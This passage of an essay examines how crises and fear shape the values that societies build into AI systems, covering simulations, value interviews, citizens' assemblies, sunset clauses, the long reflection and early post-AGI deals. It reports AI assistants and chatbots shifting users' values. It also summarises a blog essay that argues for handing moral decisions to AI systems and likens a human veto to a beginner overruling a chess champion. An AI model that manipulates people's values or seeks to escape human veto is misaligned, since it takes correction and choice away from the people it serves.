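Sudden changes produce a similar pattern. If conditions jump once and then stay put, the equations for one person imply that her values cover half the distance to the new best values in about 14 steps without the assistant, 25 at the default settings and 80 if α is 0.5. In one simulation, a population with α at 0.5 was still far from the best values when the run ended, 120 steps after a very large jump, while a population with α at 0.1 had recovered quickly. The equations imply that after a single jump the population at 0.5 would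 also recover eventually, provided its assistants kept learning.

A fixed target removes that possibility. Suppose the region permanently builds the quiet-year rating of 4.0 into every assistant, and conditions change so that 5.0 would serve people best. With λ at zero and the other settings at their defaults, people's ratings settle at 4.33, because the assistants hold them two-thirds of the way back from 5.0 to 4.0. A later survey would find 4.33, and the designers might conclude that residents had never wanted much more security than the baseline recorded.

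People in the model don't notice this happening. They use an assistant more when its estimate matches their values, whether or not those values fit the conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Under steady drift, the gap between a person's values and the assistant's estimate depends on the speed of the drift and on λ, but not on α. People whom the assistant holds back a lot therefore see no more mismatch than people it hardly affects.

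The effect can spread to institutions that respond to public opinion. In another version of the model, conditions depend partly on what people value. If institutions follow the public as fast as people adapt to conditions, conditions change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. Assistants at the default settings reduce this from half to a third.

As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the assistant pull less, and learn faster, whenever a person's values no longer fit the conditions. A real assistant would need to know which values fit the new conditions, and the researchers accept that developers would have to rely on rough substitutes for that knowledge.

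They also acknowledge that the model can't distinguish a useful change from a harmful one, such as a loss of support for human rights. This limits what it can show about fear. The simulations assume that conditions have changed and people ought to catch up. If a false report instead frightens the claims worker while conditions stay the same, the assistant's old estimate helps her recover at first. At the default settings, half the effect of the scare is gone in about 5 steps, compared with 14 without the assistant. But nine-tenths of the effect takes about 60 steps to fade instead of 45, because the assistant has meanwhile learned some of her fear and passes it back to her.

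A slow-moving target protects people from a scare but holds them back after a real change, and designers may not be able to tell the two apart during a crisis. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who thinks people whose values change should base their choices on a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. An assistant that learns only from a person's history gives her future values no weight. But a frightened person may be a poor judge of what she will value later, and the region's surveys contain no data on those future values.

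The model shows what follows from its assumptions, not how large the effects are. A step doesn't correspond to any number of days or years, and nobody has measured α over years of daily use. In the AI persuasion experiments, most of the effect of a single conversation wore off. The simulated population also has no births or deaths, so the model can't describe a region where children grow up with the system.

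### Asking what people attend to

Designers could also change the question they ask. In a 2024 experiment described in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman asked people what they pay attention to when they make a choice that matters to them. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation. Only the second counts as part of a value in this method, because it concerns something she cares about for its own sake.

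The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult messages to a chatbot: a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old behave, or a question about what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol had used on 6 January 2021. A GPT-4 interviewer then asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan, the interviewer asked what good it protected, or when the participant had lived by it. The interviewer then wrote a "values card", a short list of the things the participant pays attention to, which the participant could edit.

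Next, participants read stories that GPT-4 had written about a person who moved from one card's value to another's, and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second. The cards and arrows form the moral graph. The researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the leading values for each kind of situation. PageRank passes support along the arrows, so if people judge value A wiser than value B, and others judge value D wiser than A, D gains from both judgments.

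The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. About 89% felt that the process represented them well, and the same share thought their value ended up in a fair position. The value most common among women who had considered an abortion, which the researchers called "informed autonomy", rose towards the top as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers hadn't told the system whose experience was relevant, so this is some evidence, though from only one value on one topic, that the method can find and use what experienced people know. In the region, the people with relevant experience might be those who have lost their work.

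Other results are weaker than they look. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted a method that outsiders would find hard to manipulate. As evidence, they report that people who began with ideological slogans felt as well represented by their cards as everyone else. But this measures satisfaction, and a campaign could presumably shift people's answers while leaving them satisfied. A bigger problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. The researchers acknowledge this risk of bias and suggest replacing the invented stories with real accounts of how people changed.

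Anthropic has since conducted 80,000 interviews by chatbot, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. But the chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested shifted people's reported values, so an AI interviewer could influence the cards it writes. In 2025, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman extended their approach with other researchers, arguing that markets and democratic institutions, as well as AI systems, need richer descriptions of what people value.

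For the claims worker, the interview would probably work better than the questionnaire. Asked why security comes first, she might say she looks at whether her family could stay in their home if her next contract ended. In the quiet year, she might have said she looked for work that left her free to decide how to do it. Those two cards conflict less than her two rankings did. Another resident might offer a third value, such as a guaranteed minimum income that lets people take risks. She might have called it wiser than her own value in the quiet year, and might also call it wiser than the one she holds today.

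It is less clear that the interview removes the influence of fear. Fear works partly by directing attention, and a values card records what a person attends to. A month after her dismissal, the claims worker may notice every threat to her home and hardly think about independence, and her card would record that accurately. If her neighbours are frightened too, they may judge the move towards safety to be wise. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions in a calm year and in a crisis, building a graph from each set of answers, and comparing which way the arrows point.

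### Assemblies that met in a crisis

Members of a citizens' assembly usually deliberate for several days rather than 15 minutes, hearing evidence and talking to people unlike themselves. Nelson says the positions they reach are less likely to change quickly than answers to a poll, though he gives no measurements. A few assemblies have met during crises.

In November 2009, a year after Iceland's banks collapsed, more than a thousand Icelanders, most of them picked at random, met for a day to discuss the country's values. They put honesty first. The crisis had clearly influenced them, since many Icelanders blamed the collapse on dishonest bankers, but they didn't turn towards order or tradition. A second forum and an elected group of citizens then worked towards a new constitution. About two-thirds of voters supported the draft in a 2012 referendum, but parliament never adopted it.

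Ireland held a constitutional convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians from 2012 to 2014, partly while the country still depended on an international bailout. In 2013 its members voted by a large majority to allow same-sex marriage, and the public agreed in a referendum two years later. Years of recession had evidently not made them insist on tradition on that question.

Climate Assembly UK began meeting in January 2020 and finished online during the first lockdown. Seventy-nine percent of its members agreed that the government's economic recovery measures should help the country reach net zero emissions. But they had spent three weekends on climate change before the lockdown, so they were hardly typical of the frightened public.

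These cases suggest that people can deliberate sensibly in a crisis. They don't show that deliberation removed the effects of fear, because no similar group considered the same questions in calmer times. Assembly members also live through the same crisis as everyone else. Learning the facts should correct a false belief about unemployment benefit, but it won't improve a member's finances, and someone with three months' savings may leave as worried as she arrived.

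Fear can also change what members say without changing what they think. In the French assembly that met from 1789 to 1791, radical delegates insisted on roll-call votes, and lists of those who had opposed them circulated in Paris. Many delegates then spoke and voted against their convictions. The delegates who drafted the US constitution in 1787 met behind closed doors, partly so that they could change their minds without embarrassment. Secrecy also made it easier to strike bargains they might not have defended in public. An assembly on AI could publish its evidence and discussions but keep individual votes secret, which would protect members whose employers or neighbours had strong views.

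### Decisions that people can undo

Since none of these methods reliably separates fear from insight, designers have reason to make reversible decisions. Nelson describes democratic government as a process of trial, error and adaptation, and wants American states to try different rules for AI and learn from the results. A region could do the same on a smaller scale by making its system more protective during the layoffs, as residents say they want, and setting a date to decide again.

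If the region reviewed the system every two years, and people's answers returned to normal when conditions did, the system would follow crisis values for at most two years after the disruption ended, instead of the seventeen in the earlier example.

Much depends on what happens to a decision if nobody acts on its review date. A decision with a sunset clause lapses unless people renew it, whereas one under ordinary review continues unless they change it, which favours whatever is already in place. New York's voters decide every twenty years whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution, and they rejected one in 1977, 1997 and 2017.

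Even a sunset clause may not undo what people decided in a crisis. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Members of Congress may have reviewed the provisions calmly and still approved of them, or four years of use may have made the new powers seem normal, as a protective AI system might seem after people had lived with it for a few years.

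Frequent reviews have a drawback too. If the designers reset the system after every survey, they will sometimes respond to sampling error or a temporary shift in opinion. They could wait until two surveys in a row support the same change. In the earlier example, a crisis raised the share of residents above the designers' threshold from 48% to 54%. Under this rule, the system would not have changed if the next survey had found 49%. But if the danger was real, waiting for a second survey would have delayed protection that residents needed.

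A review date does little good if the region can no longer do without the system. To remain able to leave, the region would have to retain staff who can run the services themselves, store earlier versions of the system, and avoid contracts that make leaving too expensive. It could also keep a few districts on the old arrangements. If residents there came to value security less after the crisis while residents who lived with the system did not, the designers would have reason to suspect that the system was influencing the answers.

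Some effects would remain whatever the next review decided. The region could restore its old rules for unemployment benefit, but it could not give back a home that a family had lost while the system delayed their claim.

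## Postponing lasting decisions through a long reflection

Review dates only help with decisions that people can reverse, and settling other star systems or giving a superintelligent AI system permanent control may be irreversible. Some philosophers would put such decisions off until humanity has worked out what is worth wanting. By then, any fear caused by an AI transition should have faded.

### Survive first, then reflect

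The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known account of this idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He thinks humanity should first reach existential security, then hold a long reflection, and only then act on its conclusions. *What is existential security* takes Ord to mean that the total risk of extinction, or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential, has to stay low over all future time. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview from around the book's release, he compares the first phase to putting out fires and installing alarms and sprinklers. The reflection would last as long as necessary and should reach conclusions that people would still accept a thousand years later.

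William MacAskill, another philosopher, had already described the idea in two 2018 interviews, which MichaelA (2020) reproduces at length in *Quotes about the long reflection*. MacAskill notes that past societies felt sure of terrible moral views. Aristotle, for example, thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. People today probably make errors just as bad, so MacAskill wants them to keep their options open until they have had time to find those errors.

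EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths of centuries or more (Ord), perhaps tens of thousands of years (a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute), thousands or millions of years (Wei Dai) and perhaps a million years (MacAskill). MacAskill has also suggested 10,000 years, so the figures are illustrations rather than estimates. He says the Earth has another half a billion to a billion years, and the stars a hundred trillion. As a proportion, 10,000 years out of a billion is like seven hours out of an 80-year life, and a million years is like a month.

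Suppose that waiting a million years reduces the future's value by 0.1%, in proportion to the time lost, and that a permanent mistake would reduce it by half. Waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the mistake by more than 0.2 percentage points.

This calculation leaves out the chance that humanity dies out while it waits. A risk of 0.1% per century would add up to about 10% over 10,000 years and to near certainty over a million. Ord estimates existential risk this century at about one in six. At that rate, humanity would have less than an even chance of getting through four centuries, which is why he puts security first.

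### What waiting would correct

A few years would be enough to deal with much of the distortion a crisis might cause. The false report about unemployment benefit would come to light within months. If the claims worker's new concern for security faded as quickly as the Finnish pupils' did, waiting centuries would add nothing. Ord and MacAskill want so much time because they worry about errors like Aristotle's, which people make while calm and can pass on for many generations.

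People will stay afraid as long as the causes of their fear remain. Existential security would remove the threat of catastrophe, but some people might still be unable to pay the rent. MacAskill suggests that humanity might also deal with poverty and other pressing problems before it begins to reflect. For the claims worker, solving those problems first would probably matter more than the length of the reflection.

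A longer wait could help more with unfamiliar questions. MacAskill expects people in the reflection to understand the world much better than people do now. AI systems could offer them arguments, and even new kinds of moral experience, while leaving the judgments to them. The region's residents can only guess whether a system trained on a dead woman's messages should go on advising her children, but people whose grandparents had grown up with such systems would know much about their effects.

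A long reflection could also include more people. The claims worker's son was too young for the quiet-year survey, but he and his children could join a debate that lasted for generations. MacAskill imagines ten billion participants. With that many people, individual lapses would cancel out, but an error that everyone shared would not.

### What waiting would leave alone

People would begin the reflection with the values they already had. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, points out that Aristotle may have defended slavery because his society depended on it. Philosophers in a long reflection might likewise defend whatever their own society depended on. If it had created and destroyed trillions of conscious AI systems on the way to security, they might be reluctant to conclude that those systems had mattered. A lasting change in values from the AI transition would also carry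 over into the reflection. If the claims worker's son still put security first at 40, he might teach his children to do the same.

To limit this influence, MacAskill would commit humanity in advance only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge, more empathy and more cooperation. But someone would still have to decide who sets the agenda, which changes to forbid in the meantime and how to count votes. They would probably do so during the transition or soon after it. A frightened public might give a security agency the power to forbid changes, and the agency could influence the debate long after the fear had gone.

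MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view if there is one. If they didn't, he would be more inclined to doubt that one exists. But agreement would be weaker evidence than he suggests, since people who had lived under the same institutions for centuries might agree because of those institutions.

It is also unclear who would do the reflecting. When an interviewer suggested to Ord that the reflection might turn into ordinary tribal politics, he agreed that public debate today falls far short of what the reflection would need. He took some comfort that philosophers and writers can discuss the ideal future quietly, because hardly anyone is fighting over it yet. That quiet depends on most people staying out of the discussion, so it would be hard to maintain with MacAskill's ten billion participants.

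Meanwhile the region still has to decide how soon to pay unemployment benefit. Ord and MacAskill are concerned with irreversible decisions on a cosmic scale, and their proposal offers little guidance on the AI systems that people would use every day while they reflected. Those systems could gradually change their users' values.

### Whether humanity could keep to a pause

Stocker doubts that humanity could reach existential security without first making the decisions it meant to postpone. To end the risk of nuclear war, for instance, humanity might need a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. MacAskill imagines that people may have enhanced their intelligence before the reflection starts, but whether to change human nature is one of the questions they would reflect on.

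Defenders can reply that early decisions do little harm if people can undo them later. Stocker accepts this for some environmental damage, but not for human enhancement or certain political reforms. The objection is strongest for the last two cases, which may be the ones that security requires.

A pause would also reward whoever broke it, since the first group to settle the galaxy might gain so much that it had no reason to wait. If groups expected someone to break the pause, they would see less value in waiting and have more reason to go first. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this. For a reflection of 10,000 years, those institutions would have to last about 500 generations, nearly all of which would make sacrifices without living to see the result.

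The economist Robin Hanson takes the point about government further in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that irreversible change is common and usually comes from many people making similar small choices, whose combined effect is far too expensive to reverse after a few decades. For example, nobody decided that so many cities should depend on cars. A government could guard against asteroids and nuclear war without controlling daily life, but to prevent this kind of change for centuries it would have to control nearly everything.

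Hanson also fears that the reflection would never end. People would get used to a world in which nothing changed except philosophical opinion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, causing the lock-in that the reflection was meant to prevent.

One reply is that humanity would need to forbid only changes that are irreversible even in principle, not those that are merely expensive to undo. But with enough money and cooperation, people could in principle undo almost anything short of extinction, so this ban would forbid very little. Others reply that people lived in nearly static societies for most of history and can tolerate one again. That tolerance makes the pause more feasible, but it also makes people more likely to never want to leave it.

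Some defenders accept that a long reflection would be unpleasant and argue that the alternatives are worse. Without one, AI might destroy humanity, or economic competition might change people's values beyond recognition. Hanson values a future of rapid, unplanned change much more than they do, so part of the disagreement is about values rather than feasibility.

A sunset clause that took effect every fifty years would stop a small group from prolonging the pause indefinitely. But the pause might then end in a year when people were frightened or angry.

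Much of the difficulty with a long reflection comes from its length. In *For A Deep Reflection*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog writes that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal. The blogger concedes that nobody could stop progress for 1,000 years, but suggests that reflection with the help of AI might soon achieve more in a few years than people alone could in 1,000.

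Stocker considers a similar idea. He cites estimates that all the humans who have ever lived performed a total of about 10³⁶ mental operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² per second. On those figures, the computer could match all of that thought in a millionth of a second. But people might make irreversible decisions before anyone had built it. Stocker also doubts that better philosophy only takes more computation, since good philosophers have often responded to the pressures of a particular time and place.

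A reader of the blogger's essay adds that people can't reason for long without testing their conclusions against the world. For instance, if each step in an argument is 99% reliable and one wrong step ruins the conclusion, a 100-step argument is sound only about 37% of the time. The reader would rather humanity reflect while it expands, so that it can learn from what it tries.

Even with unlimited time, a long reflection might not reach a single answer. Stocker, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, thinks that some good ways of living exclude each other, as those of Athens and Sparta did. There may then be no right ranking of freedom and security. Ord allows for this and says the reflection should then look for the best achievable compromise. A compromise depends on how strongly each side holds its values and how much power it has, and a crisis could have changed both.

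### An upheaval during the reflection

In an online exchange in 2019, Wei Dai described how a political upheaval could cut the reflection short. He imagined that humanity already knew how to build a superintelligent AI system but was holding back while it worked out its values, and that something like China's Cultural Revolution then broke out. During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, Mao Zedong's followers spent years persecuting teachers, officials and others they accused of clinging to old ideas. A movement so certain of its values would be tempted to abandon the delay and build those values into a superintelligent system as fast as possible, even if the haste made the system less safe.

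The other participant thought that such movements pass. He saw the end of slavery and the rejection of racism as part of longer trends that would eventually resume. Dai replied that this wouldn't help if a movement locked in its values before fading, and that new technologies might keep future movements going for longer than past ones. The other participant accepted that the danger was plausible, but doubted that anything like a long reflection would ever happen. Dai doubted it too, but thought it might be worth pushing for because he was pessimistic about faster routes to a safe superintelligent system.

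The danger grows with the length of the reflection. Suppose there is a 1% chance each century that a movement of this kind takes power and locks in its values. The chance is about 2% over two centuries, but 63% over 10,000 years. The 1% is invented, but any constant risk adds up in this way. Someone who wants to postpone decisions because the AI transition is a bad time to make them therefore has a reason to keep the wait short, because a long wait makes it more likely that a later crisis will determine the outcome.

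### Viatopia

Humanity could reduce that danger by spreading power so widely that no single movement could lock in its values. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises MacAskill's more recent proposal, viatopia, which includes this idea. A viatopia is a society that can steer itself towards a very good future without defining that future first. MacAskill thinks nobody knows enough to aim for a particular utopia, and notes that philosophers' utopias soon come to look dystopian. But if people only fix obvious problems one at a time, they may miss a threat to humanity's existence.

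The designers of a viatopia would have to decide how widely to spread power, when to make major decisions and by what process. MacAskill compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, which set up a decision-making process that left room for experiment. He wants power spread widely because any one ruler probably has the wrong moral views. He also thinks people with total power are less likely to improve their values, since they no longer have to argue with equals.

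In a viatopia, the claims worker would only have to agree to a process that kept both freedom and security open as options, rather than give a final ranking of the two. She could probably have agreed to this before her dismissal as well as after it. The process might still reflect the crisis, for example if frightened people gave emergency powers to an office that was later hard to abolish. *How to make the future better* therefore recommends sunset clauses for all major new institutions. Its example is Intelsat, the US-led project that began under interim agreements and built the first global network of communications satellites.

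### Leaving the reflection to AI

An AI system might be able to predict the result of a long reflection, so that nobody would have to wait for it. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which the system predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more the people they wished they were. The system would act where those predicted wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

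The prediction would start from people as they are on a particular date. If the system started with the claims worker a month after her dismissal, it should discard the false report and could allow for her fear to fade. The date would matter only if the system reached a different result when it started with her as she was in the quiet year. The timing problem would then return, and it would be harder to see because the system would output only its conclusion. Nobody can yet run this comparison. Standards that appeal to an idealised self also have the problems Carlsmith describes.

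A prediction that took a week would leave little time for a cultural revolution to interrupt it. But real people who reflect for centuries can object along the way, and they include generations born after the reflection began.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a June 2026 essay, the same blogger proposed giving AI systems the decisions as well. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems could become more virtuous and intelligent than people and decide fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. They would revise their values in response to good arguments, follow moral truths if there are any, and otherwise look for a compromise. For example, if ideal reflection would lead half of humanity to one moral view, 30% to a second and 20% to a third, the AI systems would act like a parliament with seats in those proportions. Unlike Yudkowsky's system, they could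 still act when people disagreed.

The essay sets conditions for the handover. People would need strong evidence that the systems weren't secretly pursuing other goals. The systems would need stable preferences, skill in philosophy and a good record on less important decisions, and they would have to be unwilling to lock in their current values. If the handover came early, a legal process should let people take back control.

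In 2018 MacAskill said it would be "reckless" to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted people to make those judgments, or at least to hand them over gradually, perhaps over a very long time. The essay replies that people have locked in harmful institutions too, so leaving them in charge isn't obviously safer. It also argues that advice from AI wouldn't be enough, because people would ignore moral conclusions they disliked. It compares a human veto over a wiser AI system to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

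But in chess everyone agrees on what counts as winning. No similar test could show that an AI system ranked freedom and security better than the claims worker did. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems surpass the best humans at philosophy. Their answers could show that a system argues well, but not that residents should live by its ranking.

AI systems that kept reflecting after the handover could in principle notice that the public had been frightened and correct for it. When the handover happened would then matter less than when a survey was taken if its results were built in permanently. But people would still choose and train the systems, possibly during the transition.

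### Agreements that can't wait

The case for postponing decisions assumes that the same options will exist later. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes agreements for which this is false. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from a policy while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house, but they can no longer make that deal after it has struck.

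The same logic applies to wealth from advanced AI. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each have either 100 units of resources or 10, with equal probability. Annie cares only about the average, which is 55. Bob is more cautious and would accept a guaranteed 31.6 units instead of the gamble. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if they turn out rich and Annie will pay Bob 8 if they turn out poor.

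| | If rich | If poor | What the prospect is worth to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob without the deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

The deal makes both parties better off by their own standards. It is no longer possible once they know whether they are rich or poor, because one of them would then be paying for nothing.

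In Forethought's most important example, the United States and China are considering a deal. Without one, either country will gain a decisive advantage and control 10,000 units of resources, leaving the other with 1. Suppose each values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, yet an equal split would give each of them 5,000. The gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets the minimum it would accept.

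| Chance that the stronger side wins | Gain from a deal, in units |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Suppose the odds are even today, but within a year both sides will learn that one of them has a 90% chance of winning. Whichever side it is, the gain from a deal will then be 6,016 units, which is 3,784 less than today. Forethought shows that in this model the expected gain never rises with time, whatever the starting odds. The terms also become less equal, since both sides will accept an even split only while the stronger one's chance of winning is below about 92%.

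Neither government needs to know what is ultimately valuable to see that a guaranteed share is better than the gamble. If they wait to make a deal until their values have improved, one of them may by then control everything and govern by its unreformed values unopposed. So even someone who distrusts both countries' values has a reason to want an early deal.

The argument also works on a smaller scale. Suppose each of the region's 1,000 residents earns 100 while employed and 20 without work, and everyone knows that AI will displace 200 of them but not which 200. They could agree that everyone who keeps a job will pay 10, giving each displaced resident another 40. Employed residents would then have 90 and displaced residents 60. Before the layoffs, each resident's expected income is 84 with or without the scheme, so anyone who dislikes risk should support it. Once the layoffs have happened,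 the 800 who kept their jobs would lose money by agreeing. In the quiet year, the claims worker could have joined the scheme while still putting freedom first.

Enforcement is the main weakness of a deal between major powers, because a country that pulled far enough ahead could gain by breaking it. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace while monitoring each other, or build AI systems to enforce the terms, but nobody has tested such systems. The problem with private deals is that courts in most common-law countries won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't yet exist.

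Fear could also lead people to accept bad terms. Suppose Bob is so afraid of being poor that he agrees to pay Annie 60 units instead of 30, in return for the same 8. He will have 40 units if they turn out rich and 18 if they turn out poor. By his calmer preferences, this deal is worth as much as a guaranteed 27 units, while his position before the deal was worth 31.6.

In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about share markets, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small group of insiders became extremely wealthy. People who need money during an AI transition might sell their claims on future resources just as cheaply.

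Forethought would therefore restrict early deals. A cap could stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their claim on future resources. Parties might have to show that they understood the terms, and an AI system they had agreed on could later cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would prove.

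Replying to finm (2026) in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests leaving even more undecided. The parties would agree now only on general principles of exchange, and trust wiser people or AI systems to settle fair terms later. That would protect them from many of the mistakes they might make because they don't yet fully understand their own values. But by then, the side that came out ahead might have the most influence over what counts as fair.
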